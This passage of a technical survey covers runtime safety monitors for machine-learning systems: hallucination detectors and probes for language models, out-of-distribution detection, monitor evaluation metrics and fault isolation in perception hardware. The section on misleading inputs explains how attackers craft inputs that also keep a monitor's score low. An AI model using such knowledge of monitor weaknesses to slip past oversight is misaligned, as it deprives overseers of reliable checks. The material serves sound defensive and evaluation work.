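Some wrong answers contradict other information the system has. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm when an object disappears from a video and then returns, which is called *flicker*. If a detector finds a pedestrian in frames 1, 2, 4 and 5, it probably missed the person in frame 3. The monitor can raise the alarm only when frame 4 arrives, about 33 milliseconds after frame 3 at 30 frames a second.

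A monitor can also check whether a detected object's size is plausible for its distance. In a simple camera model, an object's height in pixels is its real height times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away should be 85 pixels tall. If the detector reports a pedestrian 300 pixels tall at that distance, the person would have to be 6 metres tall. Some monitors learn the normal sizes at each position in the image instead of calculating them.

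Ferreira and colleagues mention systems that use a second sensor to check a network's output, either by comparing its labelled image with laser measurements or by comparing its detections in two cameras. These comparisons work for shape and position, but a laser can't confirm what a traffic sign says.

Monitors can also look for contradictions inside the network. Ferreira and colleagues describe Dissector, a tool that checks whether the outputs of different layers support the same answer. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that learns rules about the activations that accompany right and wrong answers. During operation, it counts how many rules of each kind an input satisfies across the layers. It reports the answer as correct if more "right" rules apply, incorrect if more "wrong" rules apply, and uncertain if they tie.

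Rules are easy to understand, and each alarm comes with a reason that engineers can check. Their main weakness is that they miss consistent errors. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, there is no flickering detection or impossible size for a rule to flag. A life-size photograph of a person on a wall may also pass every test except a comparison with a depth sensor.

### False statements by language models

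A language model can produce a fluent but false statement, which researchers call a *hallucination*. The probability of the exact wording is a poor guide to whether the statement is true, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measure uncertainty about meaning rather than wording (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*).

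The monitor randomly samples several answers to the same question, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. A simple version of *semantic entropy* applies the formula for the entropy of an image's grey levels to the share of answers in each group, using natural logarithms.

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" count as one meaning. If seven of ten answers mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1930, the entropy is 0.80. Ten different years would give 2.30, and ten answers with the same meaning would give 0.

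Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect *confabulations*, false answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from one attempt to the next. If a model learned the wrong year from its training data, it may give that year all ten times, and the entropy will be 0. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work. It could be one of several checks there, but it would miss a medical error that the model repeats every time. The method also multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

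#### Probes on internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and it can run while the model is writing. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations hᵢ at token i by a list of trained weights w, adds an offset b, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}.$$

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They had models write detailed texts about topics such as medicine and law, then used a Claude model with web search to label each name or date as supported or not. On Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 87%. Small trainable additions to the model raised this to 90%, but they also change the model's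 output slightly unless training prevents it. A version of semantic entropy for long texts reached 71%.

A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The AUROC was measured against these imperfect labels, so it may be higher or lower than it would be against correct ones.

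#### Performance on new topics

A probe may learn to recognize the kind of question instead of the false answer. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, show how this inflates results. They examined ReDeEP, then a leading detector, on RAGTruth, a collection in which models have to base their answers on supplied documents. For answers by a Llama 2 model, the results were as follows:

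| Task | Share of answers with false content | AUROC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 40% |
| Answering questions | 52% | 64% |
| Summarizing | 46% | 58% |
| All tasks together | – | 73% |

The combined score is higher than the score on any single task. Most answers in the structured-data task contain something false, so a detector can do well overall by rating that task's answers as likely to be false. A rule that flagged every answer in that task and no others reached 71% without examining the answers.

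The team then trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a different collection of questions. Their overall AUROCs were 48% to 55%, about the same as guessing. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) also reports that a trained probe lost much of its accuracy on other collections. *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how activations change between layers, did somewhat better, with an AUROC of at least 66% on collections it was not trained on.

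Other results are more encouraging. In *HACK* (2025), probes' performance fell by less than 5% when the researchers changed the style of prompt that led the model into error, though this is a smaller change than using a new set of questions. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on mathematical reasoning, despite being trained only on invented names and similar details. Their training set covered many subjects and types of question, which may explain the better result. Their probes trained only on short answers did not work as well on long ones.

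The most recent of these studies, *Grounding Probes* (2026), has a second model read the finished answer and places the probe on that model. This helps customers of closed models, who can't see the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The probe scored 0.894 on all RAGTruth tasks combined and averaged 0.859 across the separate tasks. Combining the tasks still inflates the score, but far less than it did for ReDeEP. Each probe works only with one reading model, one layer and one numerical precision, so an operator who changes the number format to save memory may need to retrain the probe.

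Operators should test a probe on topics absent from its training data and report the results for each type of task separately. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend comparing the probe with a trivial rule, such as one that uses only the task.

### Inputs designed to mislead

An adversarial input exploits the network's own calculations, so it can affect every monitor that relies on them. Attackers often design such inputs to produce a wrong answer with high confidence, which can't be detected by checking the largest softmax share. The changes can also be physical. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road that a network interprets as a lane.

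Activation monitors may detect an attack designed only to change the network's final answer, because the altered image can produce an unusual combination of activations in earlier layers. An attacker who knows about the monitor can look for an input that also keeps the monitor's score low, so detecting attacks that weren't designed to evade it is weak evidence of protection. Repeated runs with dropout make the exact result harder to predict, but an attacker can look for an input that misleads the network in most runs. Members of an ensemble often share weaknesses, so one input may mislead several of them.

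Some monitors check for signs of an adversarial attack. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one that transforms the image slightly and compares the network's answers for the two versions, since a carefully tuned disturbance may stop working after the transformation. Another measures how large a change the network's answer can withstand, which tends to be smaller for adversarial images. A third compares the edges in the camera image with those in the network's depth estimate and labelled image, so an attacker has to mislead several outputs in a consistent way.

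Conformal prediction loses its guarantee under attack, because an input chosen to cause an error is not exchangeable with ordinary images. Independent sensors offer better protection, since a pattern that misleads a camera network won't normally change a laser's distance measurement. But they can't check answers that depend only on appearance, such as the number on a speed limit sign.

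## Measuring how much a monitor helps

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude in their survey that no single monitor covers every risk. Engineers therefore usually have to choose and combine several, and they need to know how many wrong answers each one stops and how many good answers it blocks. Their assessment of a monitor can change completely depending on how they score it.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

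Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that other groups now use, for example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). In the simplest version, each measure is a share of all test inputs:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
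| Answer is right | Availability cost | Normal operation |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The monitor's coverage of wrong answers is the safety gain divided by the error rate, and its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of right answers. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of images, and a monitor has a safety gain of 6% and an availability cost of 9%. The residual hazard is then 4%, the coverage is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

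### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these measures on their runway detector to compare the position, image-statistics and box monitors described earlier. The 2,212 test images show 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway, reports a false one or locates it too inaccurately. They required more accurate locations than usual, which raises the error rate.

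The last column below follows from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and image statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
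| Position and boxes | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image statistics and boxes | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell by about half, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, and only about a quarter of their rejections were justified.

This is not much better than chance. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2% and an availability cost of 32.6%. The position and image-statistics monitors did little better than random rejection. Only 21% to 22% of the images they rejected were errors, compared with 20% of all images and 38% of those the box monitor rejected.

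Whether the monitors helped depends on what happens after they reject an image. If a pilot takes over safely each time, the relevant figure is the residual hazard, which halved. If the system just waits for the next image it can accept, the error rate among accepted images matters more, and it barely changed.

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement one another. Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors. Three unrelated monitors with the same individual coverage would catch about 51% on average, so these monitors overlap about as much as expected by chance. Dario and colleagues also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

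They then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. These are some of the results for the two monitors that examine the image or the network:

| Damage | Detector's error rate | Errors caught by image statistics | Availability cost of image statistics | Errors caught by boxes | Availability cost of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight defocus | 24.6% | 30% | 26.7% | 22% | 8.2% |
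| Medium brightening | 45.1% | 99% | 53.7% | 28% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 16% | 13.4% | 16% | 10.8% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 96% | 66.6% | 27% | 9.0% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 100% | 67.9% | 12% | 11.4% |

The image-statistics monitor caught most of the errors for most kinds of damage, while the box monitor caught few. But in six of the 15 tests the image-statistics monitor rejected practically every image, and any monitor that does so will catch practically all the errors. Dario and colleagues recommend using the image-statistics monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then using the box monitor on the rest. Both monitors missed most of the errors on frosted-glass images, so this arrangement has a gap there.

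### Is the input unusual, or is the answer wrong?

Researchers often test a monitor by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and measuring how well it separates them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this test is a poor substitute for measuring whether the monitor catches the network's wrong answers.

There is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. Brightening CIFAR-10 images in three steps lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. After the first step, the network still classified four out of five images correctly, so it's unclear whether a monitor should reject them. If an image has a label, it is much easier to decide whether the network's answer is wrong than whether the image is unfamiliar.

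A more serious problem is that networks also make errors on familiar images. Guérin and colleagues used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images on 27 test sets and two types of network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were altered or adversarial.

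The 7% figure depends on how many test images are unfamiliar, and such images may be much rarer in operation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a new kind of object, so the network gets all of them wrong. If it also gets 6% of the other 9,900 wrong, it makes 694 errors in total. A perfect detector of new objects would catch only 100 of these errors, or 14%.

The choice of question also affects which monitor looks best. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. They measured how well the detectors separated several pairs of groups. For three of the detectors, the AUROCs in per cent were:

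| Detector | Right from wrong answers on familiar images | Correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones | Misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images well but is no better than guessing at finding errors on familiar ones. The softmax score often doesn't distinguish errors on familiar images from unfamiliar images. This is a weakness in a detector of unfamiliar images but helps a monitor meant to stop wrong answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes the use of uncertainty scores to detect unfamiliar images, because they measure the network's uncertainty about the label, which doesn't establish whether the image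 comes from a different source.

#### The case for precaution

The main argument for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, even those the network would have got right, is that safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold outside the operational design domain, as Hodge and colleagues point out. If engineers tested a detector only in clear daylight, they have no evidence that it is reliable in fog, and a few correct answers in fog aren't enough to show that it is.

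Engineers also can't measure a monitor's coverage of errors in conditions they never thought of, because they have no labelled examples. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that engineers can measure how often an out-of-scope detector raises false alarms, but not what share of all out-of-scope use it detects, since no dataset represents everything outside the scope. With simple rules, it can be possible to estimate a minimum for that share. If half of all out-of-scope use of a system intended only for Germany happens outside the country, and a position check detects 99% of those cases, the check covers at least 49.5% of out-of-scope use.

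The precautionary argument is convincing for stated operating conditions, which are part of the system's requirements. It is weaker for a monitor that rejects images only because their statistics are unusual. It also doesn't justify ignoring wrong answers on familiar images. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise of scoring monitors on wrong answers but testing them separately against every threat that the safety analysis identified.

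### Why most alarms can be false

When a network is rarely wrong, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a network's answers are wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the monitor rejects 95 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 right answers, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are real.

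In general, if the error rate is e, the coverage is c and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{ce}{ce + f(1-e)}.$$

For the same monitor, this share changes greatly with the error rate:

| Answers that are wrong | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would therefore be very misleading about how the monitor will perform on a good network. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) gives a similar warning about software that looks for early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, where cases are rare.

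The monitor in the example is still useful if false alarms do little harm, because it reduces the error rate among accepted answers from 1% to about 0.05%. But if a person has to check every alarm, five out of six checks will find no error. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% with no loss of coverage.

Engineers can avoid this surprise by first deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does this for detectors of manipulated industrial processes. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1% means about three. The paper then reports how much each detector catches within that limit.

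### What AUROC can hide

AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance over all possible thresholds, including those that would reject half of the correct answers. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

Suppose monitor A gives 60% of wrong answers a higher score than any right answer, but can't distinguish the other 40% from right answers. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Monitor B gives every wrong answer a score within the top 40% of scores for right answers, spread evenly among them. Its AUROC is also 0.8, because a wrong answer outscores the lower 60% of right answers and, on average, half of the rest.

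| | AUROC | Wrong answers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Wrong answers caught at a 40% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.8 | 60% | 76% |
| Monitor B | 0.8 | 2.5% | 100% |

If the system can tolerate only 1% false alarms, monitor B is almost useless.

Real monitors have the same problem in a milder form. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combine a language-model agent's activations with signals visible from outside. On one test collection, the AUROC was 95.7%, but the monitor caught only 64% of the bad cases with false alarms limited to 5%, and 74% with the limit at 10%. The requirement, set before the test, was at least 80% at both limits. Adding the activations improved on the visible signals alone, but the monitor was still not good enough for its intended use.

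In surveillance video, the gap can be much larger. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined detectors of unusual events at 10 frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour. At the threshold that caught 90% of the unusual frames, the median false-alarm rate was about 31,900 an hour.

AUROC can still help rank monitors. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at 95% coverage for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. But for the hardest kinds, even the best detector raised many false alarms.

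### Results in new settings

A monitor's published score may not apply to another network or another set of images. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three published monitors on 79 datasets. Each had outperformed competing monitors in its original paper, but the team found the three no more accurate overall than a random monitor.

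The experimenters used a correlation score that is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for random ones and −1 if every decision is wrong. A monitor that reconstructs images scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. On CIFAR-10, it did better in fog (0.47) than in snow (−0.01). On familiar traffic signs, the network alone scored 0.96, and adding any of the monitors lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64. The experimenters used a small, old network and had to choose some thresholds themselves. Better tuning might have helped, but an engineer who adopts a published monitor has to make similar choices.

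Recent benchmarks confirm that a detector's performance depends on the dataset and the model. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on 17 image datasets, using models that match images to written labels. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, every detector also accepted more than 80% of unfamiliar images on at least one dataset. In a comparison of three models, the best detector changed with the model in seven of 13 settings.

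Their explanation resembles the earlier contrast between softmax and energy scores. Some detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best label, while others measure how far that label stands out from the rest. On bird photographs, a detector of the first type accepted 2% of unfamiliar images and one of the second type accepted 23%, but on ImageNet the second type did better. De la Jara and colleagues therefore reject an image if either measurement, or the original detector's score, is unusually low. With this change, a softmax-based detector accepted an average of 30.5% of unfamiliar images, down from 42.6%.

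Retraining the network can also change the ranking of detectors. Krumpl and colleagues found that the combination of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. SCALE, the best detector on ImageNet in the earlier comparison of box monitors, also had the best average rank in their study. However, its results varied widely and were near their best on the standard version of ResNet-50.

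Some scores are high because of a flaw in the benchmark. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes robot tests that end as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed attempts continue until time runs out. The total number of planning steps alone therefore separated failed attempts from successful ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but that total is only known when the attempt ends. A fairer test compares attempts that are still running at the same step.

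### Scoring the whole system

Counting wrong answers treats them all as equally harmful, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one in front of the car. The general definitions by Guerin and colleagues therefore compare what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor. For safety gain,

$$SG = \text{average of } \bigl(R_{\text{with monitor}} - R_{\text{without monitor}}\bigr),$$

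where R adds up the safety scores of everything that follows an answer. Availability cost uses a similar total for progress with the task.

A monitor was scored on the detector's errors and on accidents in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. It looked good on the detector's errors, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. But when scored on accidents, it prevented only half of them and reduced availability by 80%. The simulated car stopped for the rest of the drive at the first alarm, so one early false alarm could keep it stationary for almost the entire drive.

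A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If the monitor rejected the only good site, the drone would have to stop its motors and come down by parachute wherever it was. The monitor appeared to remove about 80% of the hazard when scored on the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when scored on where the drone would land.

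*RESCUE* (2026) examines whether acting on a robot monitor's alarms brings a net benefit. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot had made no progress for some time, and it detected 88% of failures. Because these alarms came late, on average at step 133 of 220, acting on them would have brought a net benefit only if the false-alarm rate had been 1.01% or less. The target rate was 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

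## Finding the source of a detected fault

A monitor's alarm rarely shows what needs repair. Isolation, which means identifying a fault's type and location, is harder than detection because different faults can have the same symptom. Ferreira and colleagues grouped images from a defective camera with images taken in fog, because both show ordinary scenes in degraded form. Switching to a backup camera helps if the first camera is defective, but not if there is fog.

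Symptoms inside a network are just as ambiguous. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* lists eight symptoms, each with several possible causes. For example, if most of a network's neurons stay inactive, its developers may have chosen poor starting weights, used large negative offsets or trained it in steps of the wrong size.

### Repeating the inference

An engineer can narrow down the cause by rerunning the same inference and changing one thing at a time. This requires a record of the suspect output, but not the correct answer. The system should save the input, the output, the weights in memory, any random seed, and the device and software version before a restart, which can erase this evidence.

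1. Run the input again on the same device with the weights already in memory. If the answer changes, the fault was transient or comes and goes.
2. Run it on a second device of the same type, with a copy of the weights from the first device's memory. If the answer changes, the first device's processor is suspect.
3. Load fresh weights from a trusted file on both devices. If the answer changes on both, the weights in memory had errors. If it changes only on the second, the first device is damaging its weights again.
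4. Run the fresh weights on a reference implementation, a separate program that engineers trust. If the answer changes, the usual software probably has a bug.

| Same device | Second device, copied weights | Fresh weights | Reference implementation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes, and the error doesn't return | – | – | – | Transient error in a computation |
| Changes, but the error returns later | Changes | Error returns on the first device | – | Chip with an intermittent defect |
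| Same | Changes | Same on the first device | – | Chip with a permanent defect |
| Same | Same | Changes on both devices | – | Damaged weights |
| Same | Same | Changes on the second device only | – | Stuck memory cell in the first device |
| Same | Same | Same | Changes | Software bug |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Learned behaviour or unsuitable input |

The procedure finds the part that needs repair, but the fault may have started elsewhere. If the weights are damaged, for example, the cause could be a cosmic ray or an attacker.

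Engineers reach the diagnosis in the last row by elimination, so it also includes any faults that the earlier steps missed. If a defective chip corrupted the weights during training, for example, the trusted file contains the same damage. The reference program may also share a bug with the usual one. To tell whether the cause is learned behaviour or unsuitable input, engineers have to check the operating conditions and the sensor, then try similar inputs. If the network also fails on many clear images taken within its stated conditions, the fault is probably in what it learned.

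The table is meant for cases with a single fault. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 were hard to trace partly because they overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware.

### When healthy runs differ

Several steps fail if two healthy runs can give different answers. A language model may choose tokens at random, and even if it doesn't, rounding can vary with the batch size or the type of chip. A changed answer in step 1 then no longer indicates a transient fault. Steps 2 and 4 have the same problem, because another device or program may round differently every time. Engineers can still compare a hash of the weights in memory with a hash of the trusted file, since this doesn't involve running the network.

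Fixing the random seed and the batch size removes some of the variation between runs. Engineers can measure the rest by running the same input many times on healthy devices and comparing the output scores. A difference is evidence of a fault only if it is larger than the differences between healthy runs.

Repeated runs can miss rare faults even when healthy runs agree exactly. If a defective chip gives a wrong result in a share p of runs, its chance of passing n repeats is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, the chip has a 37% chance of passing 100 repeats, and it takes about 300 to reduce this to 5%. One defect in the ByteDance study described earlier appeared once in 100 million replays, so it would take about 300 million repeats to have a 95% chance of finding it.

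### Faulty devices in a large fleet

A data centre can't repeat a test millions of times on every GPU, so operators have to decide which ones to examine. Suppose ten of 10,000 GPUs are defective, and a short test catches 90% of defective GPUs but flags 1% of healthy ones. The test will flag about nine defective GPUs and 100 healthy ones. If an independent second test of the flagged GPUs has the same error rates, about eight defective GPUs and one healthy one will fail both.

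Faults are harder to locate in large models because these run on several GPUs at once, and a wrong answer doesn't show which GPU caused it. If the error is repeatable, engineers can replace half of the GPUs with healthy ones and see whether the error disappears. Each round halves the number of GPUs that could be faulty, so three rounds are enough to find the faulty one among eight.

GPUs that do the same work can also serve as references for one another. Xia and colleagues use this idea during training, when many GPUs run the same weights on different data. At each residual connection, their method measures the *gain*, the logarithm of how much the typical size of the activations grows. It then compares each GPU's gain with the median of the others. In an invented example with four GPUs:

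| GPU | Gain | Median of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Because the method uses the median, GPU 4 barely affects the reference for the other GPUs. The method divides each difference by its recent normal variation. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the method marks the GPU with that result as the candidate and repeats the training step. Together with the team's other protections, the method increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

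Xia and colleagues designed the method for transient errors, so a single alarm doesn't prove that a GPU is defective. Repeated alarms from the same GPU would be much stronger evidence. Xia and colleagues also cite two systems for training clusters. AEGIS detects silent corruption and identifies the faulty GPU, while ByteRobust diagnoses failures and speeds up recovery. Operators who run many copies of a model for users could look for a faulty copy by sending the same test input to all of them and comparing the outputs.

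### Diagnosing a whole perception system

A vehicle has several sensors and several programs that interpret their data, and any of them may be faulty. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a way to find which are faulty by comparing their outputs.

One way to find the source of a fault is to divide the system into modules, such as a camera-based obstacle detector, and their outputs. Each module and each output has a list of *failure modes*. For example, a detector's output may miss an obstacle, put it in the wrong place or mislabel it. A consistency test compares two outputs. If the camera detector reports two obstacles and the radar reports three in an area that both can see, the test for missed obstacles fails. The failed test doesn't show which output is wrong, since the radar may have reported an obstacle that isn't there.

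A *diagnostic graph* links each test to the failure modes it checks. It also contains known relations, for example that a module has failed if its output is wrong. Antonante and colleagues compare three ways to infer the failures from the test results.

The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of failures that explains every failed test. For example, if the camera's output conflicts with both the radar's and the laser scanner's, a single camera failure explains both failed tests.

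The probabilistic method allows for unreliable tests. Let fᵢ be 1 if failure i is present and 0 if it is absent. If the test has a probability dᵢ of detecting the failure and aᵢ of a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{test passes}) = \prod_i (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}.$$

The method combines this with how often each failure normally occurs to find the most likely explanation. Suppose every d is 90% and every a is 5%, and that the camera is wrong 5% of the time and the laser and radar 1% each. If the only test compares the camera with the laser, and that test fails, the most likely explanation is a false alarm (63%), followed by a camera failure (31%). If a camera–radar test also fails and a laser–radar test passes, the probability that only the camera has failed is 81%.

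Under this formula, a test is more likely to fail when both outputs are wrong, but if the camera and the laser miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the test passes.

The third method trains a *graph neural network* on examples with known failures. The network takes the graph and the test results as input.

#### The driving experiment

Antonante and colleagues tested the methods on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in ten simulated scenarios, such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The system had three detectors, which used camera, laser and radar data, and a module that merged their results. Each of these four modules had one failure mode and each of their outputs had three, for a total of 16. The 18 tests compared every pair of outputs for each kind of output failure, and the simulator supplied the correct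 answers.

The team collected 1,650 sets of test results and used 165 of them for the final comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best of four graph neural networks in the last row:

| Method | All failure modes | Outputs | Modules | Detecting that anything is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame everything that a failed test covers | 84.9 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| Blame the less reliable module, from a fixed ranking | 92.4 | 94.7 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
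| Deterministic | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| Probabilistic | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 | 76.7 |
| Graph neural network | 92.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 76.7 |

The probabilistic method was the best at identifying failures, but it got only about 24 more of the 2,640 judgments right than the fixed ranking did. It was worse at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. The accuracy figures also overstate its practical performance, since most failure modes were absent most of the time. The method found only 67% of the failures that were present, and 85% of those it reported were real.

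The experiment tested whether the methods could identify which detector was wrong, but not why. The team counted a module as failing whenever its output was wrong, so failures caused by a defective chip or by a gap in the training data would have had the same label. After a diagnosis of "camera detector", an engineer would still have to repeat the inference to investigate the cause.

In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it, but the camera detector didn't. The monitor correctly identified the camera as the source of the fault 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view, and the camera and the laser both missed it. The alarm stopped because the sensors no longer disagreed, and it resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

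#### How many failures can the tests identify?

Diagnosis requires enough healthy modules to contradict the faulty ones, as the deer example shows. Preparata, Metze and Chien studied this problem in the 1960s for computers with several processors that test one another. The classical condition for identifying up to t faulty modules is at least 2t + 1 modules, each tested by at least t others.

For t = 1, three sensors are enough. The table assumes that a comparison passes if both sensors are right and fails if exactly one is wrong:

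| Faulty sensor | Camera–laser | Camera–radar | Laser–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Laser | fail | pass | fail |
| Radar | pass | fail | fail |

Each row is different, so the results identify the faulty sensor. With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is faulty. Three sensors are not enough to locate two faults. If the camera and the laser make the same error, they agree with each other and disagree with the radar. The results then match the last row, and the system wrongly identifies the radar as faulty.

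The theorem that Antonante and colleagues use has a third condition, on how the tests connect the modules. Suppose six modules are split into two groups of three, and each module is compared only with the other two in its group. This satisfies both parts of the classical condition for t = 2. But two matching faults in one group look the same as a single fault in its third module, and there are no tests between the groups to tell the two cases apart.

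The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. In the driving experiment, the tests could identify up to five simultaneous failures if every test failed whenever something it checked was wrong. The number fell to three if a test could pass, but only when everything it checked was wrong. It fell to zero if a test could pass whenever anything it checked was wrong, as the deterministic method assumed in the experiment.

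### Can activations reveal the cause?

Reading the cause from the activations during the original inference would be much quicker. FACER, which Schorn and Gauerhof introduced in 2020, looks like a step in this direction. Gauerhof describes in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* how FACER sums each feature's activations over the whole image and passes the results to a small network. That network can use different sets of weights to check for input noise, unfamiliar objects or hardware faults.

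However, each set of weights gives only a yes-or-no answer, and a "yes" doesn't reliably identify the cause. In tests on images with eight kinds of disturbance, a detector trained on Gaussian noise also raised alarms for three other kinds of grainy noise. This overlap helps with detection, because a detector can catch disturbances that its designers didn't include, but it makes the cause harder to isolate. The experiments didn't test whether the hardware detector stays silent when the input is noisy, which an engineer would need to know.

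Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) separated hardware faults from input faults in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*. They observed that a harmful bit flip usually makes a few activations enormous, while noise, blur or low contrast shifts many activations slightly. Their monitor adds up the activations for each feature, as FACER does, then records the smallest sum, the largest sum and the sums at nine evenly spaced ranks in between. For example, a layer's largest sum might normally stay below 40 and its median between 5 and 9. A largest sum of 3 million with a median of 7 would then suggest a bit flip, while a largest sum of 38 with a median of 12 would suggest a disturbed image.

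A decision tree, which is a series of such comparisons, then classifies the fault as a memory error, noise, blur or low contrast. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, average precision for distinguishing memory faults from input faults was 95.7% to 98.3%, and average recall (the share of harmful cases caught and assigned correctly) was 94.9% to 99.6%. Results were nearly as good with only two to four of the recorded values.

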